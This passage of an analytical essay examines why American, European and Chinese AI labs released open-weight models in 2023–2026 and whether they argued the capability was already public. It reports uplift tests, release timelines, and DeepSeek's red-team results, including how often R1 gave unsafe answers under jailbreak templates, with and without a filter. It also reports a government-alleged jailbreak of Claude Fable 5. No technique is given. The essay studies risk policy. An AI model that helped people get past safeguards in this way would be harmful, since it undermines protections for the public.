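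Falcon was free for commercial use weeks before Llama 2 was, so Meta may have been matching a rival's terms, but two months is too short to tell whether Meta was responding to Falcon or following an existing plan. Later developers mostly cited Llama 2 to show that their own models performed better. Mistral advertised its 7-billion model as better than the 13-billion Llama 2, and Mixtral as better than the 70-billion one. Mistral also warned that the chat version of Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanisms. 01.AI used the same architecture as Llama for Yi, which is evidence of technical learning from a rival but not evidence about danger. None of these developers appears to have published a test, at release, of whether its model gave an attacker more help than the models already public. They rarely argued that the capability was already public because few people were asking them to justify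 a release.

### How marginal risk became the accepted test

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. Researchers disagreed sharply about those risks. Kapoor and colleagues argued in February 2024 that they disagreed because earlier studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions, so their conclusions could not be compared.

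Kapoor and colleagues used biological weapons as an example. One study had found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Other researchers replied that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, and the dispute was about which baseline to compare the models against. Kapoor and colleagues cited two experiments in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what they would need for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since the harder steps may come later.

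They warn analysts who use a closed release of the same model as the baseline not to assume that it is safe, because users can also get around the safeguards on a hosted service. The claim that a capability was already available also depends on the cost of copying the model. They estimated that training the whole Llama 2 series would cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A government or a large company could pay that for its own model, but a lone criminal could not, so the claim was much weaker for the criminal.

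The 25 authors came from universities and civil-society groups, but also from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host open models. These ties do not discredit their method, which they used to find a considerable added risk from open image generators, but they do matter to the dispute over who has to supply the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues said the misuse studies they judged incomplete were not necessarily wrong, only insufficient to show an added risk. A developer can easily turn "nobody has shown that open models add risk" into "open models add little risk". Only the second claim supports a release, and establishing it requires measuring the added risk.

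### Llama 3.1 and the government's answer

On 23 July 2024 Meta published its next major release, Llama 3.1, and with it a test of whether the model helped people plan biological or chemical attacks. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta considered Llama 3.1 competitive with the best closed models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the test, in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers and the ability to run code. Meta found no significant difference between the groups' plans, either overall or when it separated the teams by model size or type of weapon. Experts in such weapons helped check the results. Meta concluded that release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

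Meta ran a similar comparison for hacking. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Llama 3 did not appear to raise the success rate of cyberattacks significantly compared with using the open web and no language model. Meta still advised cloud companies to run Llama Guard 3, a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks.

Meta compared Llama 3.1 with the internet, which was a stricter test than comparing it with rivals' open models, since that would probably have made its contribution look even smaller. Of the labs in this history, only OpenAI in 2019 and Meta in 2024 clearly measured how much a new model added to what was already public before saying that the addition was small. OpenAI measured how convincing the text was, which is only a rough guide to harm, and Meta measured planning, which is only one stage of an attack. "No significant uplift" can also mean that a study was too small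 to detect a modest effect. A test of Llama 3 with extra tools does not show what someone could do after fine-tuning it on weapons research.

Zuckerberg made the commercial case in an open letter on the day of the release. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, he wrote, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would for closed developers. He wanted Llama to become an industry standard so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. His last business reason, which had nothing to do with danger, was that he expected AI to remain so competitive that giving away any one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best.

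Zuckerberg said the starting point for judging danger should be whether a model could help someone do more harm than information they could quickly find with a search engine, and Meta designed its experiments to answer that question. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them. This was a prediction about availability, and Meta offered no measurements to support it. The letter contains both an argument that Meta had tested and a motive for releasing the model whatever the tests showed. Only a bad result could have revealed which mattered more, and Meta did not report one.

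A week later, NTIA published the report that the executive order had requested. It applied the marginal-risk test and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence, assess it and be ready to act, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a restriction.

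## Release dates of American and European labs after DeepSeek-R1

Five American companies made seven major releases in the six and a half months after R1. Because training a large model takes months, much of that work was under way before R1's release. The terms of a release are therefore better evidence of R1's influence than its date. Those terms include the price, who could use the model for free, how much of its reasoning users could see, and whether the developer published the weights.

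| Date in 2025 | Release | Public before R1? | What the lab said about DeepSeek | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | o3-mini, OpenAI | Yes, promised for about the end of January | Its chief executive called R1 "impressive" | Free users got a reasoning model, and a week later users saw more of its reasoning |
| 2 February | deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports | In part: OpenAI had announced o3, the model behind it | Scored it against R1 on a hard exam | Possibly the date |
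| 17 February | Grok 3, xAI | Yes, promised for the end of 2024 | Compared it with R1 on tests | Free to everyone for a time, with part of its reasoning visible |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | No date given | Compared it with R1 on tests | Reasoning visible, price unchanged |
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | No date given | Compared it with R1 on tests | Free users got it within days |
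| 5 April | Llama 4, Meta | Yes, promised for 2025 | Compared it with V3, the model R1 was built on | Open weights, as before |
| 5 August | gpt-oss, OpenAI | No, promised on 31 March | Tested it against an updated R1 and other Chinese models | OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, after two postponements |

OpenAI, xAI and Meta had told the public about o3-mini, Grok 3 and Llama 4 before R1 came out. Grok 3 came out weeks after the target set by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Anthropic and Google had given no dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether they hurried their releases.

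Most of what the labs said about DeepSeek concerned quality, and they put R1 in their charts as a competitor. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors on 29 January that the recent news had strengthened the company's belief in open models, but Meta had held that belief since 2023. In Europe, Mistral published the weights of its first reasoning model, Magistral Small, in June and kept a larger version closed. These statements and choices concern competition and don't show whether any lab had changed its estimate of the danger.

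### The o3-mini case

OpenAI previewed o3 and o3-mini in December 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said then that o3-mini would arrive "around the end of January", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, he thanked o3-mini's outside safety testers and wrote that OpenAI had settled on a final version and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks", in a post that Windows Central (2025) printed in full. Reuters also gave the end of January as the planned date in *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*. OpenAI released the model on 31 January, two weeks after Altman's post.

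R1 came out during those two weeks. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Altman responded that night, California time, in a post reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025). He called R1 impressive for its price, said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and added that "we will pull up some releases." When o3-mini arrived four days later, many readers concluded that OpenAI had released it in response to R1. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) encouraged that view with its headline, but noted that OpenAI had previewed the model a month earlier.

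Wired reported that OpenAI had brought forward o3-mini's release date in response to R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), published on the day of the release. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule.

The public record favours OpenAI's account. A few days before the launch, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* predicted a release that Thursday or Friday, based mainly on the company's earlier statements, and o3-mini came out on the Friday. Wired's sources could still be right about an unpublished internal date, because "a couple of weeks" left room for early February. In that case, R1 brought the release forward by a few days.

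Altman's post of 17 January shows that outside safety testers had finished with o3-mini, and OpenAI had fixed the version, before R1 was public. Pressure from R1 could therefore have shortened only the last steps, such as finishing the system card, the lab's report on its safety tests. In that report, dated 31 January, OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini a medium risk for autonomous misuse, the first of its models to get that rating, and it released the model anyway. SiliconANGLE also relayed a claim by Wired's sources that OpenAI had traded some "experimental rigor" for speed with o1, which it launched in September 2024. If that is right, OpenAI was already hurrying before R1 came out.

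Altman's promise to pull releases forward fits deep research better, because OpenAI launched it two days after o3-mini and had never given a date for it. It does not fit the full o3, which BGR expected him to hurry. In December he had said o3 would follow "shortly after" o3-mini. In February he announced that OpenAI would fold it into a later system instead, then changed his mind, and o3 came out on 16 April. A lab racing to answer R1 with its strongest model would probably have moved faster, but o3 was also expensive to run, which may explain the delay just as well as caution does.

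### Free access, usage limits and visible reasoning

R1 seems to have affected what OpenAI offered more than when it offered it. On 23 January Altman announced that free users would get o3-mini, in a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* (2025). OpenAI (2025) confirmed at release that free users had never had a reasoning model before. Altman's announcement came three days after DeepSeek began giving R1 away in its own app and four days before the stock market fell, so investor alarm cannot explain it. The timing suggests that R1 prompted the offer but does not establish it, because OpenAI had always presented o3-mini as its cheaper model and may already have planned free access.

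The change in usage limits is better evidence. On 26 January Altman said that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the basic paid plan, would get 100 o3-mini queries a day. When the model came out five days later, the same subscribers got 150. In between, DeepSeek had risen to the top of the app store and technology shares had fallen. OpenAI gave no reason for the increase, but competitive pressure is the simplest explanation.

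Outsiders cannot tell whether R1 lowered the price of o3-mini, because OpenAI had published no earlier price for it. McKay's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI* put the price at 93% less per token than o1's and called it competitive even with R1's. That works out to about $1.05 per million input tokens and $4.20 per million output tokens, still about twice what DeepSeek charged.

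OpenAI's o3-mini cost more than R1 and did a little better on some tests. At its highest setting, it scored 83.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against the 79.8% that DeepSeek reported for R1, and 77.0% on PhD-level science questions, against 71.5%. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. Still, the gap on the science questions would have made it somewhat hard to argue that o3-mini added nothing to what R1 had made public, and OpenAI did not make that argument. It said that it had assessed the model's risks with the same methods it used for o1, and its announcement did not mention DeepSeek.

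OpenAI also began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning. It had hidden o1's reasoning partly to keep competitors from learning from it. Pastor, in *Faced With the Rise of DeepSeek*, attributed the change to R1, and Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, described it on 7 February as coming in R1's wake. OpenAI instead told TechRadar, for *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, that users wanted to understand the model's answers and trusted them more when they could. R1 was not the only rival model that showed its reasoning, since Google had been doing so with an experimental model since December.

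Users still saw only a summary. OpenAI said it hid the raw reasoning because it was hard to understand, and that a further step removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas. Some users complained that they were not seeing the actual reasoning. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hide it. In late January it had accused Chinese companies of constantly trying to distil American models, and raw reasoning is useful for that. OpenAI therefore responded to a rival's product without giving rivals its raw reasoning to train on. It would have shown more if it had believed that R1's published reasoning made hiding its own pointless.

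### "The wrong side of history" and gpt-oss

On the day o3-mini came out, Altman and colleagues answered questions on Reddit. When asked about publishing model weights, Altman said OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (Willison, 2025). He also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority, though people usually leave out this part of his answer. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said the company might open older models that were no longer among the best.

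Asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, Altman said that OpenAI would produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He was estimating how close the competition was, and did not say that R1 had made him less worried about publishing weights. His remark is therefore compatible with the purely competitive response in the race models.

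Two months later, on 31 March, Altman promised that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months and said the company would do extra safety work because outsiders would modify the model. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that DeepSeek looked like the direct cause. Industry insiders told the magazine that OpenAI was probably also responding to business customers, who wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and to its own narrowing lead, which made a wholly closed approach harder to justify. These causes overlap, because DeepSeek had helped to narrow the lead and had shown customers an alternative.

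OpenAI then postponed the model twice. In June, Altman said it would come later in the summer because the research team had achieved something unexpected. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without giving a new date. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. By then it had also fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could and compared the result with rivals' open models.

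OpenAI's second delay is the best sign in this period that safety work could hold up a release. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, one of the strongest open models of its time. That gave any lab relying only on the "already out there" argument a new reason to go ahead, but OpenAI waited about three more weeks.

But releasing gpt-oss in August instead of July lost OpenAI few sales, because it earned its money from closed models. It could also have used the time to improve gpt-oss against Kimi K2, and outsiders could not have seen this. The first postponement is hard to attribute to caution, since Altman credited it to a research advance. Six months passed between the "wrong side of history" remark and publication. If OpenAI had been responding only to competitive pressure, it could have published one of the older models Weil had mentioned well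 before then, so it probably cared about what it released as well as how soon.

### Meta's return to open weights

By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and Western companies were trying to catch up. Meta had built its reputation in AI on open models, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had mixed open and closed releases over the previous year. Its new flagship series, Muse Spark, began as a closed product.

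That month Meta promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can be safe. His argument goes further than the "already out there" argument, because it makes wide access a source of safety. If he is right, publishing a model nobody else can match would also be fine, regardless of what was already public.

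Meta's conduct was more careful than the essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released a newer closed model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September and would not say whether it would open the weights. She also notes that the European Union's exemption for open-source AI does not cover frontier models, so opening its best model would not have freed Meta from the law's stricter duties.

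Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October, about nine weeks after the promise. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Because it was weaker than Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out earlier, some observers suspected that safety training had damaged it. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it was probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, had earlier said that the company was preparing to open that version. Lambert estimated that the extra training lowered the model's score by about one point on an index of general ability by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

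Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gave two safety grounds for the release. Meta had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and the model had met the release thresholds for the most severe risks under Meta's safety framework. Detailed results were in the model card, and a full evaluation report would follow "soon".

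Each ground has a weakness. The safety training protects mainly against people who run the model without fine-tuning it. Meta's model card also advises people to add guardrails, which an attacker will leave out. Outsiders could not read the full evaluation against the thresholds until after the weights were public, when a bad finding could no longer stop the release.

Meta did not argue that the capability was already public, though it had a better case for saying so than most labs have had. Lambert placed Meta's Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3, available since August, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, available since July. He wrote that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's choice not to make the argument is slight evidence against the idea that labs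 make it whenever they can. Meta may also have had a commercial reason, since saying that others had published better models would not help promote its own.

The argument would have been incomplete in any case. Meta promoted Muse Spark Open as the first model of its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. People who already had access to a data centre gained little from it, but those who wanted to run a strong model at home, out of sight of any cloud provider, may have gained more.

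The licence terms seem to reflect Meta's commercial interests. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and products must display the words "Built with Muse". Llama 2 had a similar rule for very large companies. Such terms can keep big competitors from profiting from the model, but they don't stop criminals who download the model from misusing it.

### Beam, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo

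Reflection AI, an American start-up, unveiled its first open model, Beam, ten days before Meta's release and published the weights on 16 October, one day after Meta. Constantin (2026) named the Chinese rival in her headline, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Marshall (2026) described the company's pitch that Beam would cost less per finished task because it needed fewer tokens, which would appeal to American companies turning to Chinese models to save money. By the companies' own scores, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

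Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 at about the same time, but had not published its weights by 17 October. Lambert said that Meta had released a better model before either competitor had published its weights. The order of events is weak evidence that anyone hurried to release first, since Meta had promised its model in August and Reflection had already finished Beam.

Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, a model for software work and other long tasks. Amazon (2026) said it released the weights because customers wanted control, either by running the model on their own hardware or by adapting it with their own data. According to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), customers had specifically asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. Amazon rents out computing power, so it can earn money from customers who run a free model on its machines.

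Amazon also published scores for its competitors, which make it possible to check how well the availability claim would have fitted each release:

| Model | Amazon's private software tasks, % | DeepSWE (public software test), % | Terminal-Bench Science, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, closed) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
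| GLM 5.3 (Zhipu AI, China) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Beam (Reflection) | 26.4 | 42.0 | 1.0 |

Muse Spark Open and Beam trail both Chinese models on all of these tests, so their developers could fairly have said that better models were already public for these skills. Amazon could have said this about Ergo only for some skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on the two public tests, but Ergo leads by about seven points on the private tasks, which Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. Ergo also leads on Amazon's test of very long tasks, 20.5% to 13.1%.

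Amazon chose and ran the private tests, and they may favour a model its own engineers built. But if the results are right, as the company says it believes, Ergo gave the public something new. None of these tests measures how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, so they can only suggest whether it is true, for the dangers that matter most, that a new release adds little to what is already public.

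The autumn releases of 2026 therefore seem to have been motivated mostly by competition. Reflection and Amazon talked about customers, cost and an American alternative to Chinese models, and Meta combined the same national appeal with its safety evaluation. Chinese developers had set the standard for free models, and every month without a strong Western alternative gave companies more time to settle on a Chinese one. R1 was nearly two years old and far behind, but labs were still responding to the competition it had made visible.

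### Did rivals follow when Anthropic held back?

A lab that learns from its rivals should also respond when one of them holds back a model. Anthropic provided a test of this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

A week later, OpenAI similarly restricted one product. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer requests about computer security, only to vetted defenders. But it kept the standard GPT-5.4 on general sale, and later that month it released a stronger successor, GPT-5.5, to paying customers. Both had tighter safeguards than the Cyber version. OpenAI may have judged that refusals and monitoring were enough protection for a closed model, which would be a reasoned disagreement with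 Anthropic. It may also have been unwilling to leave the market to competitors.

The restriction could also have had a commercial motive. A special model for trusted security teams is a product, and Anthropic's announcement gave OpenAI a reason to offer its own. The week between the two announcements was long enough to decide who could use an existing model but short for investigating whether a rival's warning was right, so OpenAI had probably prepared most of the programme beforehand.

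The test is harder to apply to developers of open-weight models, because they had less to withhold. In Amazon's comparison, Opus 5.5 solved 60.1% of the very long tasks and Ergo, the best open model, solved 20.5%. Meta is the exception. A few days before Muse Spark Open, it announced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert ranked on traditional tests behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the leading models of OpenAI and Google. Meta kept both closed, which could reflect worry about publishing a frontier model or a wish to charge for its best work.

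## Release dates of Chinese labs after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals had already fought a price war before R1. In May 2024, DeepSeek offered an earlier model, V2, at about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices, according to an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. These rivals first responded to R1 in a similar way, with new closed models, lower prices and free access. They released most of their open-weight models later.

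| Launch | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5, Moonshot | Closed |
| 22 January 2025 | Update to ByteDance's main model | Closed |
| 29 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max, Alibaba | Closed |
| 27 February 2025 | Hunyuan Turbo S, Tencent | Closed |
| 16 March 2025 | Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1, Baidu | Ernie 4.5 on 30 June |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3, Alibaba | Same day |
| 11 July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot | Same day |
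| July 2025 | GLM-4.5, Zhipu | Same month |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot | Same day |
| February 2026 | GLM-5, Zhipu | Same month |
| 12 June 2026 | Kimi K2.7-Code, Moonshot | Same day |
| 13 June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Zhipu | Later in June |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 27 July |
| 18 August 2026 | GLM-5.3, Zhipu | Same month |
| Autumn 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 4 November |

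### The first weeks

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi k1.5 just over an hour after DeepSeek launched R1, as Zheng reported in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*. A reasoning model takes far longer than an hour to prepare, so k1.5 was not a response to R1. Both companies compared their models with o1, and this shared target is enough to explain the close timing. ByteDance released its update two days later and must also have had it ready beforehand.

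Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most Chinese people are at home with their families. Baptista (2025), in *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*, took the odd date as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. That is plausible, but Alibaba can't have trained the model in the nine days since R1. It also compared the model with V3, which DeepSeek had released in December, so it may have been reacting to DeepSeek's rise in general rather than to R1 specifically.

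When Tencent released Hunyuan Turbo S, it openly contrasted the model, which replies within a second, with R1, which has to think before it answers, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Tencent releases new AI model, says replies faster than DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Tencent also said the model cost far less to use than its predecessors.

Dao Insights (2025) counted 14 new base models from ten large American and Chinese companies between January and late April, and attributed the rush partly to DeepSeek. Without a count for the months before R1, the figure doesn't establish that any company sped up its releases.

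### Baidu's reversal

Baidu, the search company, changed its policy more clearly than any other lab. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued internally in April 2024 that closed models would remain superior, according to Caixin Global (2025). Baidu had also charged 49.9 yuan a month for the premium version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, since November 2023. On 13 February 2025 it announced that the chatbot would be free from 1 April, and the next day it promised to open-source Ernie 4.5 from 30 June.

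When Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 and the reasoning model X1 on 16 March, it made the whole service free, about two weeks earlier than promised, and it had also built R1 into its search engine (Fortune, 2025). It open-sourced ten variants of Ernie 4.5 on the promised day in June, according to Macao News' *Baidu ‘throws a Molotov’ into the AI world* (2025).

Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed free access to lower running costs. At an event in Dubai that week, Li gave a different reason for openness, saying that if you open a model, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it". Reuters' *China's Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open source* included his remark along with user numbers that explain his interest. In January, Ernie Bot had 13 million monthly users, compared with 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 78.6 million for ByteDance's Doubao.

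Li apparently changed his mind because of evidence, so Baidu did learn from a rival. But he had objected to open models because he thought closed ones would be better, and R1 undermined that belief. He learned about quality and popularity, and none of his stated reasons concerned danger.

### From Qwen3 to Kimi K3

Alibaba had published model weights since 2023, so R1 did not cause its openness, but *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) placed Qwen3 in the competition that followed R1. Alibaba (2025) released the weights of all eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and recommended them for phones, smart glasses and robots. According to Dao Insights, the largest needed 25% to 35% of the resources R1 did. Qwen3 therefore benefited people with modest hardware, even if people with a data centre already had R1.

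Moonshot did not release the weights of k1.5 but published those of Kimi K2 six months later. The Reuters story *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* described K2 as an attempt to regain its position in the Chinese market. KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment"?* described Moonshot as following DeepSeek's strategy of high performance, low cost and open weights. Zhipu AI, another Beijing start-up, also published the weights of GLM-4.5 in the same month as K2 and those of GLM-5 the next February, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

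By 2026 the labs were also competing for attention. The Edge Singapore reported that Moonshot launched K2.5 shortly before an expected DeepSeek release and soon after its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax had raised more than $1 billion between them by listing in Hong Kong. Moonshot launched K3 just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, with a DeepSeek model again expected soon, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot said that K3 performed competitively with Claude Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) called the most advanced model then widely available.

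Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. It announced the publication date, 27 July, on launch day and kept to it, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019, it did not publicly name any finding that would have stopped the release. The interval therefore looks more like a short period of exclusive sales than a check for misuse.

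### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. According to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026), Anthropic said the government believed it had found a jailbreak, a way of tricking the model past its safeguards. Anthropic called the evidence narrow and unverified but complied. It could not separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone.

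The New Stack's own dates don't support its headline, which said four open models had "responded". Xiaomi had published the first, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, in April. The Canadian company Cohere published North Mini Code on 9 June, three days before the order. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code on the day of the order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, already Saturday morning in Beijing. The New Stack concluded that nobody had built any of these models in response, and that two of the releases were already under way.

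Only Zhipu visibly reacted. It opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers the next day, timing the launch to 5:21 p.m. In its launch note, Zhipu argued that frontier intelligence should not belong only to those whom a government allows to use it. It published no test scores, offered no public API and promised the weights for the following week. These gaps suggest that Zhipu may have moved the launch forward, though it must already have had the model.

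Zhipu used a government's warning about one model's safeguards to promote another model. This does not prove that Zhipu ignored the danger, because the warning was about a stronger model and that model's developer disputed it. The competitive effect is easier to see, because a company that had built its software on Fable 5 lost access to it in an afternoon and then had a reason to prefer a model that nobody could switch off. Customers wanted open weights that week because they cannot be withdrawn, which also makes a dangerous release irreversible.

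### Why the labs publish their weights

Liang explained DeepSeek's policy of openness in July 2024, six months before R1, so he did not invent his reasons to defend that release. He said that the advantages of secrecy are temporary and that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. He thought that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that it earned respect and attracted talented people, who enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that DeepSeek would stay open.

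He also said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. A lab that is short of chips gives up little by opening its models, because others then serve customers it could not serve itself. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argued that opening the model could let Moonshot benefit from other companies' computers.

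Open weights can also bring in money. Liang told investors in May 2026 that business customers were DeepSeek's biggest source of revenue, according to leaked minutes that ChinaTalk analysed in *The DeepSeek Thesis*. DeepSeek's licence lets companies run its models on their own machines for free, so ChinaTalk reasoned that these customers must be paying for DeepSeek's own service. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote in an internal letter that revenue from overseas programmers had quadrupled since November 2025, KrASIA (2026) reported. Cursor, an American code editor company, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

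Changes in licences suggest that revenue became more important as the models improved. Moonshot asked only that very large commercial users of K2 display the model's name, but Willison (2026) reported that it required large companies selling access to K3 to sign a separate agreement. Lambert explains that developers use such terms to get a share of hosting companies' income. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, then added conditions for the largest companies in the GLM-5.3 licence. DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence, which fits Liang's account of his motives better than a purely commercial explanation.

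Labs most often give adoption as their reason for releasing models. Alibaba's Qwen team said it wanted researchers, developers and organisations around the world to build on Qwen3, according to heise's *Qwen3*. But Lambert finds that Western open models are used far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. If he is right, Chinese labs have to stay ahead on quality to win the same users, which gives them another reason to release often.

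No lab argued in these statements that its model was safe to publish because others had already published something similar. Liang came closest when he said that closed companies cannot keep their lead, but he was talking about business. He also said that copying takes time and money even when the technology holds no secrets, which suggests that publishing a finished model does make a difference. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could each have pointed to R1 but apparently saw no need to. These labs published most of the strongest open models of 2025 and 2026 for other reasons, so labs evidently don't need the "already out there" argument to release a model.

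### What DeepSeek tested

Chinese companies have said less about risk than American ones, according to experts cited in tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025). DeepSeek is a partial exception because it published detailed safety results with the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025.

Its researchers wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, and used an OpenAI model to judge the answers. They also combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. They tested R1 both with and without the risk-control system from DeepSeek's own service, which compares users' questions with a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. The scores for American models include whatever filters their developers run.

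| System | Unsafe answers to plain questions, % | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks, % |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (OpenAI) | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek rated R1 without a filter as about as safe as GPT-4o. That holds for plain questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often. DeepSeek attributed the weakness of open models to missing filters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because V3 and Qwen2.5 also had open weights and did much better than R1. People who download R1 get the version that scored 85.9%, and DeepSeek could only recommend that they add a similar filter.

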